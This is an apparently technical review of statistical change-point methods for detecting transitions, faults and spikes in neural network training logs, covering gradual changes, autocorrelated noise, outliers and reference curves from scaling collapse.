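Repeating the run with other seeds is a better check on whether an extra state is real than a lower BIC. BIC can fall because the state fits a chance feature of one run, but that feature is unlikely to recur at the same point in 40 runs. More seeds also reveal rare training paths. If one run in ten takes such a path, five seeds will miss it 59% of the time and 40 seeds about 1.5%.

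However, seeds can also agree because they share a trend, and the single path of the ordinary CIFAR-100 runs may reflect only that. Stronger evidence would be a state change whose timing varies between seeds and correlates with something measured separately, such as the step at which test accuracy rises. The modular-addition runs allow this comparison because they differ so much. The average distance between two runs' shares of time in each state was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for CIFAR-100.

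Nobody will train a 375-billion-parameter model 40 times, so with a single large run the best substitute is probably to fit several numbers of states to more than one signal and trust only the boundaries that stay at about the same step across those fits. These boundaries could still mark a change in the learning rate or the data, so they need checking against the run's schedule before anyone attributes them to the network.

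## What if transitions are gradual or overlap?

A boundary that stays at the same step in every fit can still be misleading if the change was slow or if two changes happened at once. Most change-point methods assume that transitions can be separated, with enough stable data on both sides of each one to detect it.

### How far apart must changes be?

Let Δ be the shortest stretch between changes. For jumps of size κ in *n* readings with noise σ, the spacing limit that Wang and colleagues proved is, up to a constant factor,

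$$\kappa^2\Delta \;\ge\; \sigma^2\ln n .$$

Well below that limit, any method will give dates for some records that are wrong by at least an eighth of the record's length on average.

With the constant set to 1 for illustration, a 0.1-sigma jump in 10,000 readings needs about 920 readings on each side. In a record of 100 checkpoints, a 1-sigma jump needs about five on each side, but a 0.1-sigma jump needs 460, more than the record contains. Even with 50 checkpoints on each side, the smallest jump that satisfies the limit is 0.3 sigma.

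Practical methods need more than the limit. Fitting a break at a jump with Δ readings on each side lowers the misfit by κ²Δ/(2σ²), which exceeds the Bayesian penalty of 2 ln *n* only at about four times the limit. A one-sigma jump therefore needs 18 checkpoints on each side, or 90,000 steps if a team tests every 5,000 steps, as the K2 Team usually did.

### One slow change or two at once

When a method that looks for jumps fits a single step to a gradual change, the best break falls where the curve crosses the midpoint between the averages of the two segments. For a slow, symmetrical rise, the method therefore places the change point in the middle of the rise, even though nothing in particular happened then.

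The table shows the dates that penalised least squares would give for a record of 100 checkpoints with the Bayesian penalty of 9.2, ignoring the scatter that noise adds. In the second column, the mean rises steadily from checkpoint 30 to checkpoint 70. In the third, two equal rises overlap, one from checkpoint 20 to 60 and the other from checkpoint 40 to 80.

| Total rise | One slow change | Two overlapping changes |
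|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | none | none |
| 1σ | 50 | 50 |
| 3σ | 41, 59 | 41, 59 |
| 6σ | 37, 50, 63 | 34, 50, 66 |

The number of change-point dates depends on how large the rise is compared with the noise, so a less noisy test score would seem to show more transitions in the same network. The dates also can't be used to distinguish one slow change from two overlapping ones, because both give identical dates at a rise of 3σ.

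### Methods for gradual change

Smooth-transition regression, for which the economist Timo Teräsvirta set out a standard procedure in 1994, replaces the jump with an S-curve:

$$y_t=m_1+\frac{m_2-m_1}{1+e^{-\gamma(t-c)}}+\varepsilon_t .$$

Here *c* is the midpoint of the change and γ is its speed. The middle 80% of the change takes 4.4/γ readings, so the fit gives a duration as well as a date. The duration is hard to estimate when the change is fast, because few readings fall inside it. (In Teräsvirta's models, the transition often depends on an earlier value of the series instead of on time.) To look for overlapping changes, a researcher can add a second S-curve and check whether the fit improves enough to justify three more parameters.

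Testing for a transition has the same problem as testing for an extra regime. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are equal, *c* and γ can take any value. The usual solution is to replace the S-curve with a polynomial and test whether its terms improve the fit. If time is the transition variable, those terms would also improve the fit to an ordinary trend.

Sometimes it is useful to know when a gradual change began. Vogt and Dette (2013), in *Detecting gradual changes in locally stationary processes*, estimate this date without assuming what shape the change takes afterward. They compare the running total of the first *s* readings with the straight line it would follow if the mean were constant. The largest gap between the two stays moderate until the mean starts to change, then grows as *s* increases. The estimated onset is roughly the value of *s* at which this gap passes a threshold, which they set to limit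 the chance of dating the onset too early.

Limiting the chance of dating a gradual change too early makes the estimated date late. Suppose a record of 10,000 readings is flat for the first half and then rises by a thousandth of a sigma per reading. Allowing a 5% chance of an early date puts the estimate roughly 500 readings late. Sampling the same period 100 times as often would cut the error to about a tenth of its size for a jump, but only to about a third for a ramp. The method also requires a flat start. A test score that stays at chance until a skill forms meets this requirement, but a falling loss does not.

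The narrowest-over-threshold method, published by Rafal Baranowski, Yining Chen and Piotr Fryzlewicz in 2019, can find several changes in one record. It tests many random stretches of the record for a single change and keeps those where the evidence passes a threshold. It dates the change in the narrowest of these, which is the least likely to contain a second change, then repeats the search on either side. The change can be a bend between two straight lines, so the method can date the start and end of a ramp.

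Bends take more data to detect than jumps. If the slope changes by *r*, with Δ readings on each side, allowing a bend improves the fit by about *r*²Δ³/(24σ²). For the slow change in the table, with 30 readings on each side of a bend, the improvement is about 6 for a total rise of 3σ, which is below the penalty of 9.2, and about 25 for a rise of 6σ, which is above it.

### Splitting up the loss

Kangaslahti and colleagues use a method called POLCA to find sudden gains that don't show up in the average loss. POLCA splits the loss by example and by direction, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. It uses the directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature at successive checkpoints. For each example, it multiplies the slope of the loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved along it, adds a small correction for curvature, and sums the results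 over training. It then groups examples whose loss curves have similar shapes.

The main test used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. One skill was carrying a 1 from the previous digit. The table compares ways of splitting the loss, and its middle column gives the highest share of carries in any cluster.

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in best cluster | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
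|---|---|---|
| Loss on each answer digit | 51% | 0% |
| Split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Split by random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Split by high-curvature directions (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

POLCA clearly found a skill that the undivided loss curves did not separate. The last column is weaker evidence of sudden learning. A cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough if the sharpest bends in its curves come, on average, after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened. Every curve has a sharpest bend, so this rule would assign a breakthrough date even to a perfectly smooth curve. Random directions separated the carries almost as well but gave hardly any hidden breakthroughs, so the number of hidden breakthroughs depends heavily on the choice of directions.

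They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and found clusters that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. In some of these clusters, the loss along one direction dropped suddenly while the overall loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and they have not tried it on large models.

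### Following individual features

Researchers can also look inside the network for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a magazine title. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to rebuild the network's activity from a few patterns at a time. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) applied autoencoders across checkpoints and report clear thresholds in training time at which features emerge. But researchers who fit a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint have to match the features across checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes this matching as error-prone because autoencoders trained from different seeds find partly different features. A mismatch could make a continuous feature seem to appear or vanish.

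A crosscoder avoids having to match features between checkpoints by fitting all the checkpoints together. Each feature has one activation for a given piece of text, shared by all the checkpoints, and a separate output pattern for each checkpoint. The size of that pattern measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and a penalty pushes that size towards zero at checkpoints that don't use the feature.

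*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000. Some then appeared abruptly and others grew gradually. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

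The spacing of the checkpoints limits what these histories can show about speed. Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000 and then come every 1,000 steps, so a feature that took 400 steps to form could seem to appear all at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds features still changing after accuracy plateaus, from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract features.

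### Stages in the local learning coefficient

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides training into stages using a single number, the local learning coefficient λ. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, and one whose effect grows with the fourth power of distance adds a quarter. So λ roughly measures how many weights the network is effectively using.

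λ is estimated by taking random steps around a checkpoint, with a pull that keeps the weights close to it, and multiplying the average increase in loss from the checkpoint by a fixed constant. In theory λ is defined only at a minimum, which a network in mid-training has not reached, but the estimates were stable in practice.

They then smooth the curve of λ over training and place a boundary wherever it levels off. These are the points where its slope against the logarithm of the step number is zero, or where the slope's absolute value reaches a local minimum below a set tolerance. This method divided the training of a language model with 3 million parameters into five stages.

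| Steps | Main development |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and uses position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| After 17,000 | None identified |

The boundaries are pauses between periods of change, so the rule doesn't require the changes to be sudden. It also doesn't separate the skills completely. The previous-token heads kept developing during the fourth stage, and heads that later formed the induction mechanism had begun to work together in the second stage. The first four stages appeared in all five seeds, but three seeds had two extra stages late in training.

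Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the tolerance and the use of logarithmic time. The slope against ln *t* is *t* times the slope against *t*, so a peak in λ occurs at the same time on linear and logarithmic axes. But a brief slowdown in a curve that keeps rising may count as a boundary on one axis and not on the other.

### Many small jumps or one smooth change?

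Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most often used ones first. If the *k*-th quantum is useful on a share of examples proportional to *k*^−(α+1), the loss after learning *n* of them is

$$L_n \approx L_\infty + A\,n^{-\alpha},$$

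where *A* is a constant. This is a smooth curve made entirely of jumps.

They demonstrated the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones in a particular set of three bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, with α set to 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly.

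Even if every quantum arrived in a single step, the detection limit implies that a monitor could see only the first few in the average loss. Michaud and colleagues assume that, when a network sees each example once, the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used. With α = 0.4, the size of the *k*-th jump is then proportional to *k*^−1.4, and the gap before the next jump is roughly proportional to *k*^0.4. The quantity κ²Δ therefore falls as *k*^−2.4 and is about 250 times smaller for the tenth quantum than for the first.

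The pattern is less clear in real language models. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, and only some tokens had a single sharp drop. This could be because most tokens depend on many quanta. They concede that it may be simpler to treat the improvement as smooth, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also models a task as discrete subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

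The evidence so far favours a mixture. The artificial task shows that jumps can average into a smooth curve, but Ge and colleagues found both sudden and gradual growth in real features.

### How to tell them apart

The most direct way to tell whether a suspected transition is gradual or abrupt is to save checkpoints much more often around it. If a fitted S-curve stays the same width in training steps and now spans many checkpoints, the change is gradual. If the width keeps shrinking as the checkpoints get closer together, the change is abrupt at every spacing measured.

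The test also needs several seeds and a fixed set of examples that depend on one skill. Each run should have its own curve, because averaging runs that jump at different steps produces a gradual rise. Each example within a run should also have its own curve, since the run's score can rise slowly either because each example improves slowly or because different examples switch from wrong to right at different times.

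Some scores make smooth progress look like a jump, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 about emergent abilities. For example, if a test gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, a network that gets each token right independently with probability *p* passes with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
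| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The average log probability of the correct tokens would show the steady improvement.

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a network's distribution of text outputs differs between the checkpoints before and after each candidate date, which avoids the need to choose a task score. Peaks in that difference mark possible transitions, and different prompts gave peaks at different times. The method still requires choosing a time scale, because the number of checkpoints on each side determines which changes stand out. The paper uses evenly spaced checkpoints. This matters because the difference that slow drift causes between neighbouring checkpoints grows with the square of the gap, so a gap three times as wide would make the difference nine times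 as large and could create a false peak.

A logarithmic time axis can create the same impression by eye. A score that rises at a constant rate from step 0 to step 100,000 completes a tenth of its rise by step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the other nine-tenths occupy the last fifth of the plot and look like a late surge.

Grokking plots often show training steps on a logarithmic axis. In the division task of Power and colleagues, this makes generalisation look like a fairly quick rise, but the rise took up nine-tenths of the training steps.

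## What if a regime is not stationary inside?

Even a training run with no transitions violates the third classical assumption, that each regime is stationary. The loss keeps falling, and losses at nearby steps tend to be high or low together. The noise also changes size during the run, and some losses fall far outside its usual range. Each of these produces false change points in a different way, and each fix has a drawback.

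### A steady decline

Suppose the loss falls in a straight line by a total of *D* over *n* readings, with noise of standard deviation σ. A method that fits flat segments, such as PELT, can only approximate the line with *K* steps. Within each segment the line drops by *D*/*K*, and its mean squared distance from the segment's average is a twelfth of the square of that drop. If each segment costs *p* ln *n*, the total cost of the fit, apart from the noise, is

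$$\frac{nD^2}{12K^2\sigma^2}+pK\ln n ,$$

which is smallest when

$$K^3=\frac{D^2\,n}{6\,p\,\sigma^2\ln n}.$$

In the artificial record with no change point, *D* is 0.5, σ is 0.03 and *n* is 10,000. With the Bayesian penalty (*p* = 2), the best fit has about 29 segments, and so about 28 false change points. Neighbouring segments differ by only about 0.6σ, but each lasts about 340 readings, so the Chow statistic between them is around 56 and every false change point would look highly significant.

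| Version of the record or penalty | Segments fitted |
|---|---|
| As above | 29 |
| Half the noise | 46 |
| Ten times as many readings of the same curve | 59 |
| Penalty eight times as large | 15 |

Better data make the problem worse, and raising the penalty helps only slowly because of the cube root. Removing every false break would require a penalty of about 174,000 instead of 18.4. With that penalty, a method would detect a jump in the middle of a flat record of this length only if the jump exceeded eight standard deviations.

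The natural fix is to fit sloping lines. *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) introduces CPOP, which finds the connected straight lines that minimise squared error plus a penalty for each bend. In one example, a record of a bacterium's rotation, a fit with flat segments divided each period of steady turning into several short pauses, whereas CPOP fitted each period with a single slope.

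CPOP needs a more complicated search than PELT because neighbouring lines must meet. For each possible date of the last bend, it stores the lowest value of the objective as a function of the curve's height there, then discards the functions that can no longer give the minimum. Maidstone and colleagues report that 10,000 readings with about 100 bends take a few minutes, and that the time grows slightly faster than the square of the length. At that rate, a log of 1.1 million losses would take weeks. Fearnhead and Grose (2022), in *cpop*, shorten the search by allowing bends only on a coarser grid of dates. Their version also accepts unevenly spaced readings, which suits measurements taken at checkpoints.

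Loss curves are rarely straight, so CPOP can report false bends too. If the artificial loss followed a parabola that levelled off at the end, with the same total drop, the same kind of calculation gives about five straight segments. These have about four false bends between them, compared with 27 false jumps from flat segments. A bend in CPOP's fit therefore doesn't prove that anything happened at that step.

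Differencing is a quicker repair. It replaces each loss with its change from the previous one, which turns a steady slope into a constant. But it also turns a lasting jump into a single unusual reading and raises the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 1.41. A jump of one standard deviation in the original losses becomes one reading 0.7 standard deviations from normal, which is too small to notice.

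Differencing also makes changes in slope harder to detect. Fearnhead and Grose show a simulated record whose bends are obvious by eye but almost vanish after differencing. With 100 readings on each side of a bend, fitting lines to the original readings improves the fit about 1,700 times as much as fitting flat segments to the differences, if the second method treats the differences as independent.

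### Correlated readings

In the simplest model of dependence, each reading's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. Two readings *k* steps apart then have correlation φ^*k*. Over a long stretch of *m* readings, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1+2\phi+2\phi^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

At φ = 0.9 the last factor is 19, so the average's standard deviation is √19 ≈ 4.4 times what it would be for independent readings. A limit set at five standard deviations by the usual formula is actually at 1.15 standard deviations.

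| φ | Standard deviation of a long average, relative to independent readings | True position of a nominal five-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 14.1 | 0.35 |

A Gaussian average exceeds 1.15 standard deviations about 13% of the time, compared with once in 3.5 million for a true five-sigma limit. The correction applies to averages and running sums, so it affects a CUSUM much more than a limit on single losses.

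Engineers can create this problem by running a detector on a smoothed loss. If each smoothed value is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.1 times the new loss, the smoothed series has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9 even when the raw losses are independent. Detectors should therefore run on the raw losses.

One fix is to raise the penalty or threshold to match the true variance of an average. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that this worked surprisingly well for φ up to about 0.5, but less well above that.

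Another approach is to chart forecast errors. In 1988 Layth Alwan and Harry Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model to a process, predicting each reading from the earlier ones, and plotting the errors on a control chart. SAS's *Strategies for Handling Autocorrelation* lists Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts as options for those errors. If the model is right, the errors are independent and the usual limits apply.

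The drawback is that the forecasts adapt to a fault. Suppose φ is 0.9 and the mean rises by one standard deviation of the readings. The first forecast error then averages 2.3 of its own standard deviations above zero, because the forecast does not yet reflect the shift. Later forecasts include nine-tenths of the shift, so their errors average only 0.23 of those standard deviations. A Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits has a 24% chance of catching the shift at the first reading and about one chance in 290 at each later reading. In *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, Wardell derives the full distribution of these delays for general models of this kind.

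A CUSUM of the errors does better because it adds up the small remainders. It still takes about 19 times as long to detect a shift as it would with independent readings, because correlated readings contain that much less information about the mean, and no chart can recover the missing information.

Charting the original readings can work when a fault's effect builds up gradually to a large deviation. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* points out that this happens in many factories, because the inertia that correlates the ordinary noise also spreads out the effect of a fault. A fault in an optimizer might behave this way because its errors accumulate in the weights, whereas a corrupt batch of data would affect the loss immediately.

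### Breaks, drift and long memory look alike

Choosing the right repair requires knowing which kind of departure a record contains, and economists found decades ago that the data may not settle this. They distinguish three explanations for a series that wanders:

- A break is a rare jump in an otherwise steady mean or trend.
- A unit root means that the series contains a random walk, so every shock has a permanent effect.
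- Long memory means that correlations fade so slowly that even distant readings are related.

Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that the standard unit-root test tends to misclassify a series with a single break as a random walk. Earlier tests had found unit roots in nearly all of 14 long US economic series. Most of those findings disappeared once Perron allowed for one break at the crash of 1929. The unit-root finding for a separate series, postwar quarterly output, also disappeared once he allowed for a break at the 1973 oil shock. In 2001 Francis Diebold and Atsushi Inoue showed that a process that rarely switches regimes can appear to have long memory.

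Conversely, a pure random walk, which has no breaks, can be mistaken for a series that has them. Fitting one flat mean to its first half and another to its second reduces the expected squared error by 50% compared with a single mean, so a break test that assumes independent noise will almost certainly report a change.

Romano and colleagues tried to separate jumps from a random walk and from simple autocorrelation with a method called DeCAFS, which models all three at once:

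$$y_t=\mu_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_t+\delta_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t=\phi\,\varepsilon_{t-1}+\nu_t .$$

In this model, the mean μ drifts by a small random amount η at every reading and jumps by δ at a few of them, while the noise ε is autocorrelated. The correlations in ε fade geometrically, so the model leaves out long memory. In the fit, the penalty for drift is proportional to its square, while each jump adds a fixed penalty β. For 10,000 readings, with β = 18.4, a one-step change in the mean counts as a jump if it exceeds about 4.3 standard deviations of the usual drift.

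DeCAFS estimates the size of the drift from differences between readings up to 15 steps apart. The variance of those differences keeps growing with the gap if the mean is drifting, but levels off if the noise is only autocorrelated. When the autocorrelation φ is very close to 1, however, the variance keeps growing well past 15 steps, so the noise looks like drift. In simulations where the mean followed a slow sine wave without any jumps, DeCAFS misclassified the wave as autocorrelated noise about half the time and reported extra false changes.

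On a well-known record from a probe lowered down a borehole, a standard method found far too many rock layers. Raising its penalty to allow for autocorrelation still left too many, but DeCAFS gave a sensible number. Allowing for drift reduces the power to detect jumps, however. When the mean drifts, readings far from a jump don't help to detect it, so lengthening the segments eventually adds no more evidence. If the drift per reading is a tenth of the noise, a 1σ jump improves the fit by at most about 5, however long the record. A jump must be about 1.9σ to overcome a penalty of 18.4.

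A loss curve also drifts mostly downward, but DeCAFS models drift as a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down. Subtracting a smooth trend from the curve first would make it fit that assumption better.

After an alarm, waiting may be enough to tell a real shift from a chance deviation. At φ = 0.9, less than 1% of a chance deviation remains after 50 readings, so a deviation that persists is probably a real shift. At φ = 0.999, about 95% would remain, so waiting 50 readings would not distinguish the two.

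### Noise that changes size

Break-dating methods usually assume one noise level for the whole record. In a stretch where the noise is twice that level, the Chow statistic is four times too large, so a penalty of 18.4 acts like one of 4.6. That is close to the Akaike penalty, which lets through many false breaks. Where the noise is half the assumed level, the same penalty acts like one of 74, and the method misses real jumps.

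The noise can change during a training run for several reasons. If the batch size doubles, the noise from the choice of examples falls by a factor of 1.41. Gradient norms also vary. *K2-Horizon* reports that the flagship's gradient norm exceeded 1.0 on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, so an alarm set at 1.0 would have sounded about three times as often in the first phase.

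The usual fix is to divide each squared error by the variance of the noise at that reading. Fearnhead and Grose's software does this for piecewise-linear fits, but the user has to supply the variances. If they are estimated from a moving window, as in the rolling K2 spike score, a fault that makes the loss erratic also raises the threshold for detecting it. Charting the spread separately avoids this, as long as the chart's baseline doesn't move with the fault.

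### Extreme readings

Squared error gives a large spike too much influence. Putting one reading in its own segment requires two change points, which add a total penalty of 36.8 (18.4 each). If the reading is more than about six standard deviations from its neighbours, separating it reduces the squared error by more than that penalty. The flagship K2 run's one-step spike of 15 standard deviations would therefore count as a complete regime.

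With a milder loss function, such as absolute error, a reading only has to be more extreme before it gets its own segment. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) prove in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* that this happens to a sufficiently extreme reading under any unbounded loss. They recommend the biweight loss, which equals squared error up to a distance *K* and stays at *K*² beyond it. With *K* = 3σ, no reading can add more than 9σ² to the total loss, so giving a single reading its own segment never saves enough to offset the penalty for the extra change-points.

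In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, the biweight loss recovered the underlying means best in almost every scenario, and it usually gave up little accuracy when the noise was nearly Gaussian. Fitting a million readings with it takes about four seconds on a laptop. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) uses the same capped loss in an online detector.

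However, the method misses short disturbances. At a penalty of 18.4 and *K* = 3σ, a large disturbance that returns to the old level has to last about five readings before the method gives it its own segment. Half of the flagship's first-phase spike episodes were too short for this. That is fine when looking for lasting changes, but spikes need a separate alarm.

Combining repairs can also make detection slower. Fearnhead and Rigaill analysed the borehole record with its outliers left in, using *K* = 2σ and a penalty of 70 to allow for autocorrelation. Those settings rule out any segment of 17 readings or fewer. When run online, the method took 21 to 27 readings to detect most changes and 40 to detect the last. This delay could be acceptable for losses logged at every step but would be far too long for test scores.

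### Comparing a run with a reference

The repairs so far are attempts to model how the loss falls. If earlier runs show the normal loss curve, an engineer can instead subtract it from the current run's loss and monitor the difference.

Chemical engineers faced this problem with batch processes, where temperature and pressure change throughout each batch. Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, compare each new batch with past ones at the same stage. Their method subtracts the average path of these measurements over a batch and uses principal component analysis to summarise how good batches usually vary around it. It then checks whether a new batch varies in those ways and by a normal amount. Nomikos (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Batch Processes*, emphasises that the method needs only a database of past successful batches, not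 a chemical model.

This approach handles both trend and changing variance because each stage has its own mean and spread. But it needs enough past runs to estimate them. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation at a given step is typically off by about 35%, so a team with few runs would have to pool neighbouring steps. Doan and Srinivasan list other difficulties in *Augmented dynamic PCA approach for online monitoring of multi–phase batch processes*, including batches of unequal length, key events that come at different times, and missing future data for a batch still in progress.

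Neural networks of different sizes have different losses and training lengths, so their curves need rescaling before anyone can compare them. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, plot

$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(x\,t^\star)-L_0}{L(t^\star)-L_0},$$

where *x* is the fraction of training completed, *t*\* is the full length of training and *L*₀ is the estimated loss that no amount of training would remove. In their experiments, the rescaled curves of different models nearly coincide, which they call collapse.

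A simple model explains why. Suppose the loss of a network with *P* parameters after *t* tokens is *L*₀ + *t*^(−μ) + *P*^(−ν), in suitable units. For a fixed amount of computing, the best balance of size and training length satisfies μ*t*^(−μ) = ν*P*^(−ν). Substituting this into the rescaled loss gives

$$\ell(x)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1},\qquad r=\frac{\nu}{\mu},$$

which doesn't depend on *P*. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, but Qiu and colleagues also found collapse with other schedules, each of which had its own common curve.

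For transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained with a learning rate that fell to zero, the rescaled loss curves varied less across model sizes than the original curves of a single size varied across seeds. This held for up to the last half of training. It happened partly because the formula includes each run's final loss, which cancels much of the variation between seeds. An engineer watching a live run doesn't have that final loss.

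Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extend the result to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They divide each loss by its final value without subtracting *L*₀. The curves coincide when the models share a learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same optimizer timescale,

$$\tau=\frac{B}{\eta\lambda D},$$

where *B* is the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) and *D* now the total number of training tokens. The timescale is roughly the fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its updates. Meta's Llama 2 models did not keep these quantities constant, and their curves do not coincide.

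The conditions may be looser in practice. Four K2-Horizon models followed nearly the same normalised curve even though the 3.7B model was trained on about 5,800 tokens per parameter and the 32B model on about 680. This agreement is visible in a plot, but inspecting a plot is a weaker test than measuring the deviations. *Abra* (2026) measured the deviations for six image-generating models and found that the curves came together, to within the noise, in the first 15% of training.

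### What departures from the reference reveal

The best evidence for using collapse as a monitor comes from one faulty run. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model whose smoothed loss rose suddenly after 90% of training. Comparison with a 500-million-parameter model's curve showed that the loss had started to diverge at about 60%. At 234 tokens per parameter, the gap between those two points is about 126 billion tokens.

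The earlier date also helped the team find the cause. They stopped suspecting repetitive data late in the run when they noticed that the divergence had begun as the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. They then tested other batch sizes and found a numerical bug in the code that computes the loss, which appeared only when the batch was divided in certain ways. After they fixed the bug and restarted from a point before the divergence, the loss followed the reference closely.

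This shows that a reference curve can be used to date the start of a slow fault much more accurately than the raw loss. The detection delay is still unknown, because the 60% mark is where the curves began to separate in hindsight, and an alarm would have needed further steps to confirm the separation. Bergsma and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate for such an alarm.

Some departures from the curve were harmless or had known causes. Models trained on 20 tokens per parameter deviated slightly at the start, which the paper attributes to warmups that took up different shares of training. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models departed from the curve late in training because their training loss fell unusually fast, while their loss on held-out text stayed on course. Held-out loss would therefore be a useful second check before anyone stops a run.

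Qiu and colleagues deliberately produced departures by keeping the same learning rate for networks of different widths. The rescaled curves separated even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. The comparison can therefore reveal a badly chosen setting before it does visible harm, but an engineer who only wants to know whether a run is failing may count that as a false alarm.

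Estimating the unknown final loss can also hide a fault. Bergsma and colleagues choose the value that best aligns the new run with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. If a fault that began before that window had raised every subsequent loss by 2%, the estimated final loss would also be 2% higher and the difference would vanish. Predicting the final loss from smaller runs avoids this problem but depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

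Sudden spikes and hidden faults need monitors other than a reference for the loss. The four K2-Horizon models followed the same curve even though each had between 30 and 403 accepted spike episodes. Such a reference would also have given no early warning of the failures that Chen and colleagues traced to rounding error, because the loss looked normal until late in training.

### When no comparable run exists

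A team training its largest model so far can do a small reference run. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the data and therefore about a hundredth of the compute. The run is worth doing if the team can match the other settings.

A formula may also be able to predict the curve's shape. Bergsma and colleagues use a power law in the fraction of training completed, plus a term that follows the learning rate. They fitted this formula to models with 111 million parameters, and it closely predicted the curve of a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Across their tests, the prediction error was about twice that of fitting the formula's two main parameters to each curve separately.

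Without either, the run has to be compared with its own history. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) tests each proposed update to the weights on the same 16 held-out examples. If the loss on them exceeds its running average by more than a set amount, the program rejects the update and restores the previous state. Using fixed examples removes the noise from changing batches, but the test adds a calculation to every step.

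To test the method, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps in runs of 250 steps. A fault that severe is easy to detect, so the test gives little evidence of how the method handles ordinary ones. The rule rejects any update that would take the held-out loss more than the set amount above its running average, but the average itself can rise, so a slow deterioration could pass one small step at a time.

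### Planned changes

Some of the clearest changes in a training log are ones the team made deliberately. In 1975 George Box and George Tiao published a method for such cases, called intervention analysis. It treats a planned event as an explanatory variable with a known date:

$$y_t=b_t+\omega\,s_t+\varepsilon_t .$$

Here *b* is the expected course without the event, *s* is the shape of the response, ω is its size and ε is noise that may be autocorrelated. At the event, *s* jumps from 0 to 1, then stays there for a lasting shift or decays for a temporary effect. The detector monitors what remains after subtracting the fitted response.

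The flagship K2 run's change of data is an example. The loss was 0.88 before the switch. It was higher by 0.22 at first, by 0.13 around step 50,000 of the new phase and by 0.10 at the end. A permanent rise of 0.10, plus a temporary one that starts at 0.12 and halves every 25,000 steps, reproduces all three figures. But three adjustable numbers can usually match three averages, so the match doesn't confirm that the loss followed this curve. The optimizer and learning rate were also restarted at the same step as the data change, so we can't tell from the log how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take small runs that make one change at a time.

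A planned decay of the learning rate needs a different response because its effect builds up over many steps. The easiest solution is a reference curve with the same schedule, since it already includes the expected drop. The formula that Bergsma and colleagues fitted can also generate such a curve, because it takes the learning rate as an input.

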